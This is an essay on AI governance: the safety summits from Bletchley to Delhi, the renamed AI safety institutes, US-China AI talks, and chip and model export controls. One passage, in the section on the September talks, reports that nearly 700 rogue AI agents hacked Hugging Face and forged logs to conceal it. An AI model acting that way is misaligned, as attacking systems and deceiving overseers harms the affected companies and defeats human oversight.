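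China was not a member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), from IAPS, a research organisation on AI policy, listed possible Chinese membership as an open question. The members planned to study the capabilities as well as the risks of advanced AI, run joint tests and share results from their own evaluations (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). If China joined, the other members would have to hold back some of that material or set up a smaller group within the network.

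American, British and Singaporean experts led the first joint exercise, which tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had already published. They tested its general academic knowledge, its ability in several languages and its tendency to invent facts that weren't in a text it had been given. The exercise could reveal very little sensitive information, because none of these subjects is close to weapons or hacking and anyone could download the model.

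The most useful finding was that small differences in test method, and in how testers optimised the model, could change the results. Two institutes might therefore disagree about a model's danger only because they set up the test differently. But to find the cause, they have to tell each other how they ran the model, which can include their elicitation methods.

The United States drew a line between safety and capability even among allies, sharing general methods with them but running its more sensitive national security tests itself. When the network launched, the American institute also set up a national taskforce with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other bodies to test AI in areas such as nuclear, biological and cyber security. One purpose of the taskforce was to maintain American leadership in AI, according to a 2024 fact sheet on the network's launch from NIST,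 the standards agency that houses the institute.

### Paris and "AI opportunity"

France named its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit and co-chaired it with India. The organisers chose five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Severe risks fell mainly under the trust theme.

About 60 countries and international organisations, including China, India and the European Union, signed the summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. Its priorities included wider access to AI, a competitive market, good jobs and environmental sustainability. The signatories also wanted AI to be safe and secure, but they set no thresholds for severe risks. Ministers at Seoul had hoped to have proposals for those thresholds ready by then.

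US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He criticised excessive regulation and said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". But he was as firm as the previous administration about guarding capability, promising to protect American AI and chip technology from theft and misuse and to keep adversaries from acquiring threatening capabilities.

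The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the statement. The British government said that it agreed with much of the text but found too little practical clarity on global governance and too little on the harder questions of national security. The broad agenda had produced a text that the United States found too restrictive and Britain said was too weak on serious dangers. China, which had refused the narrower statement at Seoul, signed this one.

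### New names for old institutes

Three days after the Paris summit, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The renamed centre would still test for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, and would also assess foreign AI systems.

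The international network followed in December 2025, when its members met in San Diego and adopted its current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became the network's coordinator. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) described the name change as part of a trend. The new name arguably describes the work better, since the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives the network's purpose as measuring "the capabilities of advanced AI".

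In 2026 NIST also renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which supported the American institute and had been joined by more than 280 outside organisations. It is now the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, and its aims include AI adoption and the use of American AI technology. But NIST also restarted the consortium's group on chemical and biological security.

The institutes thus dropped "safety" from their names but kept much of their work on severe risks. The change may affect what partners are willing to tell them more than it affects that work. A foreign government might share a worrying test result with a body whose job is to prevent harm, but hesitate if that body also promotes its own country's AI industry or compares rivals' models. The new names also make it harder for officials to say which meetings are about safety and which are about capability.

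The network continued with the same ten members. In July 2026 it met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on best practice, written for independent evaluators. The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, keep records and improve elicitation until a test shows the model's best relevant performance.

The network's published advice on elicitation covered general procedures, not the particular tricks that work best on the latest models, so it was less sensitive than it might first appear. In a separate article, the Canadian institute proposed a similar compromise for test results: being as open as possible about methods while withholding weapons-related and hacking datasets and details of jailbreaks. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that publishing those could help someone misuse a model or spoil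 the test.

### Delhi

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and organised it around people, planet and progress. By the end, 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom, had endorsed its declaration.

The Delhi declaration has seven themes: access to AI resources, economic growth and social good, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills, and efficient AI systems. Its main initiatives are voluntary:

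- a charter on spreading access to the basic resources for AI,
- a platform for copying successful uses of AI from one country to another,
- a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices for trustworthy AI,
- a network of scientific institutions that use AI.

On risk, the governments called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and emphasised technical solutions and voluntary measures by industry. They set no thresholds for dangerous capabilities and did not commit to testing models before release. The United States could therefore sign without accepting any new limits. Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

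Severe risks remained part of the meeting. Yoshua Bengio's team published the second International AI Safety Report (2026) about two weeks earlier to inform the discussions, but governments had no duty to act on its warnings.

Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

| Official name | Stated scope | Signatories of the main statement | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
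| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Misuse and loss of control of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Signed | Signed |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 27 countries and the EU (ministerial statement) | Signed | Did not sign |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, governance | About 60 countries and organisations | Did not sign | Signed |
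| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | People, planet and progress | 88 countries and organisations | Signed | Signed |

The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and Delhi. The table shows no simple rule for getting both the United States and China to sign. Both countries signed when the agenda was narrowest and again when it was among the broadest, and each time the text contained few specific requests. The Seoul ministers' statement came closest to defining dangerous capabilities, and China did not sign it.

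### The objection from developing countries

Developing countries object that an agenda limited to safety leaves out what they need most from AI. Some participants at Bletchley pointed out that many of these countries have little access to the chips, data and skills needed to build AI systems but will still be affected by systems built elsewhere. The 2026 edition of the safety report estimates that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Ministers from these regions may reasonably ask why a summit should spend two days on models their countries can't afford to use, let alone build.

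This objection challenges the basis for separating safety from capability, because access to models, chips and technical training is access to capability. When the leading AI countries agree to discuss only dangers, they protect their technology from each other, but they also delay talks about sharing it with everyone else. Wu's remark about every nation's right to AI was probably aimed at American chip controls, but it could also appeal to governments that export controls had not singled out.

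Hall and Ray credit the organisers of the Bletchley summit with inviting governments such as Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, but found that European and American institutions dominated the non-government seats. Many non-government guests learned of their invitation a month or less before the summit, and a British visa took about three weeks on average, so the short notice alone could easily keep a researcher in Nairobi from attending.

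Hosts have tried to answer the objection with funding and participation. At Bletchley, Britain and its partners announced an £80 million programme for AI in Africa. That was a modest sum for a continent, given that the UK government estimated in its own paper that developing a single leading model cost tens of millions of pounds. The Seoul ministers promised to help developing countries design and use AI. The network of institutes made inclusion one of its four areas of work, but Kenya is its only member from the developing world.

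Governments that think one forum pays too little attention to development can also turn to another. In May 2026, China and Zambia chaired a meeting at the United Nations on helping countries build AI capabilities, attended by more than 120 representatives, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026). If safety summits offer poorer countries only warnings while China offers them training and technology, summit hosts may struggle to win those countries' support for safety rules.

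### Choosing between a narrow and a broad agenda

People who favour a narrow agenda reply that a broad one crowds out severe risks. A summit lasts only a few days, ministers have limited attention, and almost every government finds it easier to talk about jobs and health care than about limits on dangerous models. After Seoul, Brookings argued that the success of the summit process would depend on staying focused on safety. Severe risks also matter to countries without frontier models. An engineered pandemic would reach them too, and many have weaker hospitals and fewer cybersecurity experts.

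What happened to the Seoul thresholds supports this reply. Ministers set a deadline, the next host broadened the agenda, and the deadline passed without agreed thresholds in the final statement. However, the American government also changed between the two summits. Vance would probably have rejected international thresholds at a narrow summit too, so the broader agenda can't fully explain the failure.

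A narrow agenda also achieves less than the Bletchley signatures suggest. Hall and Ray argue that governments may find it easier to agree on vague, long-term dangers than on present ones such as election disinformation, because nobody has to change much yet. Governments agreed on loss of control in 2023, when none of them had to stop a model or reveal a test result. Still, that agreement gave the British organisers a mandate for the scientific report, which has continued through two changes of theme.

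The length of the agenda may matter less than whether severe risks have their own meeting, with technical staff and a specific output. Seoul came close to this, with a large group signing a broad statement and a smaller one planning the detailed work, which continued after the summits had turned to other subjects. The same institutes, including the Americans, were still comparing their methods in July 2026, after the US government had rejected the Paris statement and dismissed global governance at the Delhi summit.

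Most countries do not belong to that smaller group, though. India chaired a summit without joining the network, and Brazil and China are not members either. A future host could invite more countries to joint tests on harmless subjects, as the network did with Llama, and limit the weapons tests to a smaller group. The newcomers would gain experience in testing the models their citizens use, while the existing members would reveal little. That would meet part of the demand for skills, but governments that want chips or models would still have to seek them elsewhere.

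## Writing the agenda for talks between the United States and China

The host of a large summit can draft an agenda and leave other governments to accept it or stay away. When only the United States and China meet, either can refuse an item or raise one that the other has ruled out. Since 2024, American officials have tried to limit official AI talks with China to risk, but Chinese officials have used the talks to object to American chip controls. American officials have also wanted to discuss the copying of American models, which is at least partly about who keeps the lead in AI.

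The last column of the table gives American chip policy around the time of each meeting, since the agendas mostly left it out.

| Meeting | On the AI agenda | Ruled out or left out | Who led | American chip policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | How each government understands and manages AI risk | Technical collaboration, frontier research, changes to technology controls | White House and State Department officials; a department head from the Chinese Foreign Ministry | Controls in force |
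| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | – | Biden and Xi | Controls in force |
| Beijing, 14–15 May 2026 | Best practices; keeping powerful models from non-state groups | Chip controls | Trump and Xi, with Bessent explaining the plans | About ten Chinese companies allowed to buy Nvidia's H200 chip |
| New York and Washington, 20–25 September 2026 | Shared risks, open and closed models, incident alerts | Controls on chips and chip-making equipment | Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, then the presidents | Controls in force |
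| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Nothing announced | Trump and Xi | New curbs three days earlier |

### Geneva and the nuclear understanding

Biden and Xi agreed in Woodside, California, in November 2023 that their experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The White House announced the Geneva talks as a discussion of "risk and safety". The two governments were to exchange views on how they understood and dealt with those risks, which did not commit either of them to anything.

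According to Martina and Hunnicutt's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, a senior American official told reporters the day before the meeting that the talks would not promote "any form of technical collaboration" or cooperation on frontier research, and that American technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation". American delegates could keep technical collaboration out of the talks on their own, by not discussing how their models worked. They could also refuse to negotiate over export controls, but they couldn't stop a Chinese delegate from complaining about the controls.

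Chinese delegates took a "stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure in AI, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, which the newsletter Geopolitechs (2024) translated. China also wanted the United Nations to lead on AI governance. The American delegation complained about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), according to the White House. American officials did not explain what they meant, but *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) mentions China's intrusive surveillance system as background. Both delegations went beyond shared risks, and the meeting produced no joint statement or project.

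MacCarthy and Schonander write that the discussion drifted towards politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. The delegations were more mixed than this explanation suggests. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, co-chaired the talks, but China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator also sent people. The American delegation included the Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls.

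The two governments may have wanted different things from the meeting. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the Chinese side treated AI talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, while the American side saw them as a specialist channel for managing risk. If so, a few more engineers in the Chinese delegation would not have kept chips off the agenda, because a diplomat responsible for relations with the United States could hardly avoid raising China's main grievance about AI.

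The one concrete result came six months later, in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva dialogue with this understanding. The State Department had been pressing China and Russia for such a commitment before Geneva, so the dialogue was probably one influence among several.

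MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither president's commitment depended on the other's. Each government had its own reasons for the policy, and the diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce it. This made the commitment unusually easy to agree on. It restricts what a government does with AI without restricting how capable its AI is, and neither side has to show the other a model. But it may have changed little if both governments already intended to keep humans in charge. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposes adding detailed, operational methods for assessing and controlling the risks. That would make the understanding more useful, but officials would have to say more about how their nuclear command systems work.

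### Beijing and the argument from strength

The two governments held no further official talks on AI risk for two years. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking skill alarmed governments in April 2026, helped restart the talks. American officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use it to disrupt markets and the financial system, according to AsiaOne. During the Beijing summit in May, Bessent said that the United States and China would set up a protocol on best practices to keep such groups from getting the most powerful models.

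An agenda item on keeping powerful models from terrorists concerns capability as well as safety, because it would limit who may have the models. Nearly all of China's leading models are open-weight, so their developers can't choose who downloads them. An effective protocol would therefore affect how Chinese companies release their models much more than it would affect Anthropic or OpenAI.

In an interview quoted by Avcioglu (2026), Bessent also said the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" on AI "because we are in the lead", and he doubted they would be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead. His reasoning makes some sense, because a government that is ahead can propose common rules without worrying that they will leave it permanently in second place.

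But a comfortable American lead is an awkward basis for safety talks, because talks that depend on it will become harder as China catches up, which is also when Chinese models could do the most damage. The Cold War doesn't suggest that a lead is necessary either. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements limiting nuclear missiles in 1972, when the Soviet arsenal had roughly caught up.

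Trump was less sure than Bessent that competition and safety went together. He told Fox News that it was hard to propose guardrails "when we are competing with each other", though he still wanted some. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers aircraft, beef, soybeans and rare earths but does not mention AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry announced the AI dialogue two days later, on 19 May. Chinese officials seem to have valued the dialogue early on as a diplomatic achievement, and before the September summit they were still telling their American counterparts it was a major result to aim for.

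Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks. They took about eighteen.

### New York and Washington

By early September American officials had a more detailed agenda. According to Reuters' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks*, they wanted to discuss monitoring cyberattacks carried out by AI, and had suggested that American and Chinese AI companies should "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. They worried about a future Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos. They also wanted to raise the alleged distillation of American models.

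In *Scoop*, Bessent gave Curi and Caputo (2026) a more general list of topics. He was open to discussing "shared risks", wanted to avoid a split between the two countries' systems, and expected the talks to cover both open-weight and closed models.

On 20 September Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met He Lifeng and the Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. The talks covered tariffs and investment as well as AI. All four negotiators were economic officials, whereas security and foreign policy officials had led the Geneva talks. The change brought the AI discussion closer to the officials who bargain over trade, but Greer said that controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment had not been up for negotiation (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

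The American side proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes Bessent describing the aim as moving "from opaque to more transparency". China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that the two sides had discussed issues relating to AI.

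The presidents accepted the idea later that week. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the two countries had also set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss "risks and benefits", and would hold the next exchange by November. That wording is broader than the "risk and safety" used in Geneva. Access to chips and models is arguably the main benefit China feels it lacks, so the new wording gives Chinese delegates a place on the agenda to raise it.

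The incident channel looks like the safest of the items agreed in 2026, but it could still reveal something about capability. In July nearly 700 rogue agents built on OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide it by forging logs. A warning about such an incident would help China prepare for similar attacks, but it would also show Chinese officials how well American agents can coordinate and hide their actions. OpenAI and outside researchers described this case publicly, so a government would have revealed little by reporting it. It would be much harder to decide whether to report an incident inside a company that involved an unreleased model, though the other government might most need to hear about that kind of incident.

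Samm Sacks of New America, a research organisation, expected limited results from the talks but thought a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important start. Its value will depend on whether the two countries use it in a crisis, and their older hotlines don't guarantee that they will.

### Testing practices and the Shenzhen understanding

On 10 November, Bessent offered to exchange practices for testing models before release, which went further than anything the American side had proposed in Geneva. In 2024, American officials had ruled out all technical collaboration. Testing is a technical subject, even if delegates can discuss its general steps without revealing much.

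The offer was also a little odd. Trump had signed an order in June for voluntary pre-release cybersecurity reviews of frontier models, but by early September the US government had not published the criteria. American delegates would therefore have to either share details with a rival that the American public hadn't seen, or speak only in general terms. Chinese officials had an interest in those details. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that they were concerned about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models strictly enough.

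The Straits Times reported that Bessent's offer also covered practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" of AI. Keeping human judgment in command became the main AI result of the Shenzhen summit nine days later. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the two presidents wanted a human involved in any military decision AI makes, and that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

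The two halves of Bessent's description set different limits. A drone could not choose a target alone if humans must be involved in any military decision, but perhaps it could if the limit applies only to major actions. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the two governments have not explained which operations count as major, how much human participation is enough or how anyone would check. The governments may understand the limit differently.

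VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the understanding also didn't appear in any written statement after the talks. Xinhua, as quoted by Rediff, reported that Xi had spoken of preventing security risks and ensuring that AI "remains under human control". This fits Bessent's account but doesn't mention military decisions. It also says "AI", although the White House had announced in September that the two leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Shenzhen understanding covers far more decisions than the nuclear understanding of 2024, which the White House announced officially, but it commits the two governments less clearly.

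Armed forces on both sides have reasons to test its limits. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that China's military wanted to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. Liao warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations, so a human could be involved without really deciding anything. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks before the summit.

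Asked how such cooperation fitted with winning the AI race, Bessent said the two were "very different". He had a point about the promise to keep a human in charge of an attack, because it does not restrict who may build the better model. However, a military that would gain more from full automation gives up more by keeping that promise.

### Chip decisions around the same meetings

American chip policy moved in opposite directions around the two summits in China. On the first day of the Beijing summit, Reuters reported that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. They included Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Tech Times (2026).

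At that point none of the companies had received any chips. The US government wanted a quarter of the sales revenue and required the chips to pass through American territory on their way to China. The Chinese government seemed to be discouraging its companies from buying them. By November the H200 was still the best chip Chinese companies could buy with a licence. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's efforts to develop its own chips.

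On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened the controls. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that the new measures also covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, had forecast that renting would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, with smuggled chips adding another 7%.

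In May Bessent said that he knew nothing of the H200 approvals and that such decisions belonged to the Commerce Department. By November he was defending the new restrictions himself on CNBC and playing down differences between the Treasury and the Commerce Secretary over chips.

The November curbs did not visibly spoil the Shenzhen meeting, which suggests that the safety talks did not depend on chip policy. China's Commerce Ministry said the curbs violated the two leaders' understandings, and it threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended a pause on its own export restrictions on gallium and other minerals used in chips and military equipment.

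This is some evidence that the two governments can keep the subjects apart, but it is weak because China had other reasons for restraint. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* suggests that Xi wants calm relations with the United States before an important Communist Party congress in 2027. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Commerce Ministry, said China was being patient while the United States decided what it wanted, and that China still had "many options".

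### Chip controls as China's item

Chris McGuire, who led policy on China and AI at the National Security Council under Biden, says that the American experts came to the Geneva talks to discuss safety, while their Chinese counterparts concentrated on export controls. McGuire thinks China was not interested in negotiating in good faith about shared risks, because its first priority was to catch up with the United States.

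McGuire has inside knowledge of American policy, and China's account of the meeting supports part of the claim because it mentions the protest. The public record doesn't show how much of the meeting the protest took up. The Chinese delegates also presented their views on risks and regulation, and six months later Xi agreed to the nuclear understanding without any relief from the controls.

China's conduct in 2026 fits McGuire's account less well. Chip controls did not come up at the Beijing summit, and in September Chinese officials agreed to an incident channel although the Americans had kept the controls off the agenda. Poor sales of the H200 also suggest that China's priority is no longer simply to buy whatever American chips it can get. A sceptic could reply that the channel requires China to give up almost nothing, so accepting it is weak evidence of good faith. A better test would be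 an item that requires both sides to give something up, such as a detailed exchange on testing.

China has a better case for raising US export controls at the talks than those who accuse it of bad faith acknowledge. The controls are probably the US government's most important policy on Chinese AI. American officials justify them partly on security grounds, so a Chinese delegate may fairly ask why a meeting on AI security should ignore them. The controls also affect how Chinese companies weigh speed against caution, which is a safety question.

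People can also ask for access to a capability on safety grounds. A Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that Chinese institutions could use the latest American models to protect their own networks. But they would keep access to those models out of the talks, because American politics makes it impossible for now.

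### Distillation as the American item

American officials also bring capability into safety discussions. In June, according to Reuters, the White House science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic's Fable model by distilling it to help create Moonshot's K3 model. Anthropic released Fable 5 only on 9 June and withdrew it a few days later, after the US government restricted foreign access, so either Moonshot worked very quickly or the dates are not quite right.

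Distillation does raise a safety question. Anthropic built Fable as a version of Mythos that blocks sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. A company that copies such a model may reproduce its abilities without its safeguards. If the company then publishes the weights, nobody can recall them.

However, the safeguards also limit what a copier can take. If Fable refuses to write an attack, a model trained on that refusal learns little about attacking. Moonshot could more easily have copied general skill in programming and reasoning. That skill can still make a model better at hacking, but it also makes the model commercially valuable. The accusation therefore concerns America's lead at least as much as anybody's safety. Asia Times (2026) put it in those terms when it listed the protection of intellectual property beside frontier risks as a leading subject for the September summit.

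The United States wants China to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models without permission, while China wants the United States to sell it chips that Washington has chosen to withhold. A government can reasonably think it has a stronger claim against theft than against another country's refusal to sell. But both complaints are about who may have advanced AI, so if American officials discuss distillation as a safety matter, they will find it hard to explain to Chinese delegates why chips are only a trade matter.

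An official writing the agenda could have the safety talks cover the checks that any developer should make before publishing a powerful model's weights, wherever the model's abilities came from, and leave the question of whether Moonshot broke any rules to trade negotiators. The safety item would then apply to American developers too, and the delegates could discuss it without first agreeing on who had copied whom.

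Even an agenda item on the security of open-weight models would need careful wording. MacCarthy and Schonander favour joint work on making these models more secure, but warn against using the talks to press China to restrict them. Chinese officials would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back China's AI industry, and the United States places no restrictions on its own open-weight models.

### Is safety talk a form of containment?

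Some Chinese commentators doubt that American officials mean what they say about shared risk. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration had called for the September talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and predicted more controls would follow. A blog affiliated with state media insisted that any limits on frontier AI should apply equally to Chinese and American models. When American companies called for a slowdown, China's Foreign Ministry warned against "fear-mongering".

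Cai Cuihong of Fudan University makes a more careful version of the objection. Cai supports cooperation on incident reporting and on dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, but says China would not accept being fitted into frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Cai also warns that AI security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models, scientific exchange or the movement of skilled people.

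American officials have given these critics plenty to cite. Bessent said in May that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". McGuire wants safety agreements that would somewhat constrain China's development of AI, though he would accept modest constraints on American capabilities as well. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials have defended the talks at home by arguing that they offer insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade a sceptical member of Congress, but it also gives a Chinese official who reads it good reason to say less in the meetings. The November curbs also came when the critics would have predicted them.

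Chinese officials also wanted the dialogue and repeatedly stressed its importance. China's internet regulator warned publicly in September about extreme risks from loss of control over AI, so American officials did not invent the concern. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic but recommends technical exchanges on evaluation, shared exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. Xiao worries that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack, and American experts have described this danger in similar terms.

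Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said on 1 December that the United States wanted strategic stability and was not pursuing "the strangulation of China", but he also insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). He was speaking about relations in general, and his denial would not reassure anyone who sees the chip controls as a way to keep that balance favourable.

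MacCarthy and Schonander offer a more useful reply by designing the talks so that they can't serve containment. Each side would explain how it finds and reduces particular dangers, and neither would have to make a concession in return. MacCarthy and Schonander expressly reject using the talks to limit the capabilities of Chinese models. Their design would meet Cai's demand for reciprocity, but it would give up the binding limits that some safety advocates want.

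The motives may be impossible to separate, because the same American official can sincerely fear an accident with a Chinese model and also want China to stay behind. Chinese officials would learn more by asking whether an agenda item applies equally to both countries. The incident channel does, but a rule against letting powerful models reach non-state groups could fall mainly on China because of how its companies release models, unless the two sides wrote it to also cover stolen and leaked closed models.

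### Whether to leave chips out

McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander, and Jay Kimmel would all keep export controls off the safety agenda, but for different reasons. McGuire wants tighter controls and doesn't want the United States to trade them for Chinese promises about safety. MacCarthy and Schonander think cooperation on risk is worthwhile whatever happens to the controls. Kimmel, whose survey found former officials doubtful about most AI topics, would leave the controls to economic channels.

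The obvious economic channel doesn't cover disputes about advanced AI chips. In May Trump and Xi chartered a Board of Trade, and in September it began work on lowering tariffs for $30 billion of goods in each direction. Its remit is "non-sensitive goods", which can hardly include those chips. A companion Board of Investment deals with investment. Because the AI talks also exclude chips, China's complaints go to the presidents or to Bessent and He, who also lead on AI. An official who wants to protect the safety agenda might therefore do well to propose a separate forum where Chinese delegates could raise complaints about chips, even if the American side doesn't intend to change its policy.

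Others think that talks that exclude chips avoid the main issue. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang calls science and technology the "core battlefield" between the two countries and judges that the May summit achieved almost nothing in that area. Computing power strongly affects how fast each country can build stronger models. On this view, if officials cannot discuss chips or the pace of development, they can discuss only the consequences of a race that both governments intend to continue. Employees at leading American AI companies have called for pacing frontier AI development, which the Trump administration rejects.

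Supporters of a broader agenda can also argue that the United States could relax some chip controls in exchange for China restricting the release of its most dangerous open-weight models. MacCarthy and Schonander reject this bargain. If governments trade safety measures for concessions, each has a reason to withhold them until the other offers enough in return, and a dispute over chips could then interrupt warnings about accidents.

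Leaving chips out of the talks matters more for some agenda items than for others. A warning that an AI agent has escaped is useful whichever side has more chips, so the two countries could set up the incident channel without discussing them. They could also promise to keep humans in charge of weapons. But if they agreed to limit the training of very powerful models, inspectors would probably need to know how many chips each side had and what it was using them for. Officials could discuss how to count chips without discussing who may buy them, but a country with fewer chips would have an obvious reason to bring up export controls.

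Trump and Xi are due to meet in December at the G20 summit in Florida, their fourth meeting this year. China has kept open the possibility of retaliating against the November curbs, so Xi may well raise chips there, whatever officials put on the AI agenda.

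## Sharing advanced models and chips among allies

Governments that keep AI capability from rivals usually plan to share some of it with allies, who may buy the technology, help test it or defend themselves with it. But in June 2026 the United States barred foreigners everywhere, including citizens of its closest allies, from two of the strongest American models. Several allied governments wanted this technology largely for safety, to study its dangers or to find security flaws before criminals did.

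### What a government can share or withhold

Five things matter most, and governments control each of them differently:

- **Chips** are physical goods, so a government can require a licence to ship them. Smugglers still get some through.
- **Remote computing** means renting chips in somebody else's data centre. The chips never reach the customer's country, so a rule about shipping them doesn't apply. The American curbs of November 2026 tried to close this gap for Chinese companies.
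- **Weights** are computer files. Sending them abroad probably counts as exporting technology, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.
- **Use of a model** usually means sending it prompts over the internet, so the developer can block a request or close an account.
- **Know-how** travels with people. Under American rules, giving a foreign national controlled technology inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

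A supplier can cut off access to rented chips or a hosted model at any time, but nobody can reliably take back weights or know-how once they have been shared. A cautious government might therefore let many countries use a model while sharing its weights with almost none.

### From chip controls to AI exports

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A year later it extended licence requirements to dozens of other countries, partly to stop chips from reaching China indirectly.

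In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world's countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely cut off. Most countries fell in between and faced caps on how much computing power they could import. Poland was in this middle tier, although it belongs to both NATO and the European Union. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models.

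The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, complaining that it had "stifled American innovation". Two months later Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete packages of American AI, from chips and data-centre equipment to models and applications. The aim was for allies to build on American rather than Chinese technology.

Dropping the rule also removed the planned legal category for model weights, so the Commerce Department had no ready-made control when it decided to restrict a model a year later.

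### Project Glasswing before the directive

At first Anthropic largely decided who could use Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability had alarmed governments. About 50 organisations had access from early April 2026 through Project Glasswing, and within two months they found more than 10,000 serious security flaws.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, after several weeks of work with the US government and others. Many of these partners supplied power, water, health care or communications. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

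Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays a list of 14 of the countries. The list includes Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but also India and Switzerland, which have no defence treaty with the United States. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

### The directive of 12 June

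Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters against dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

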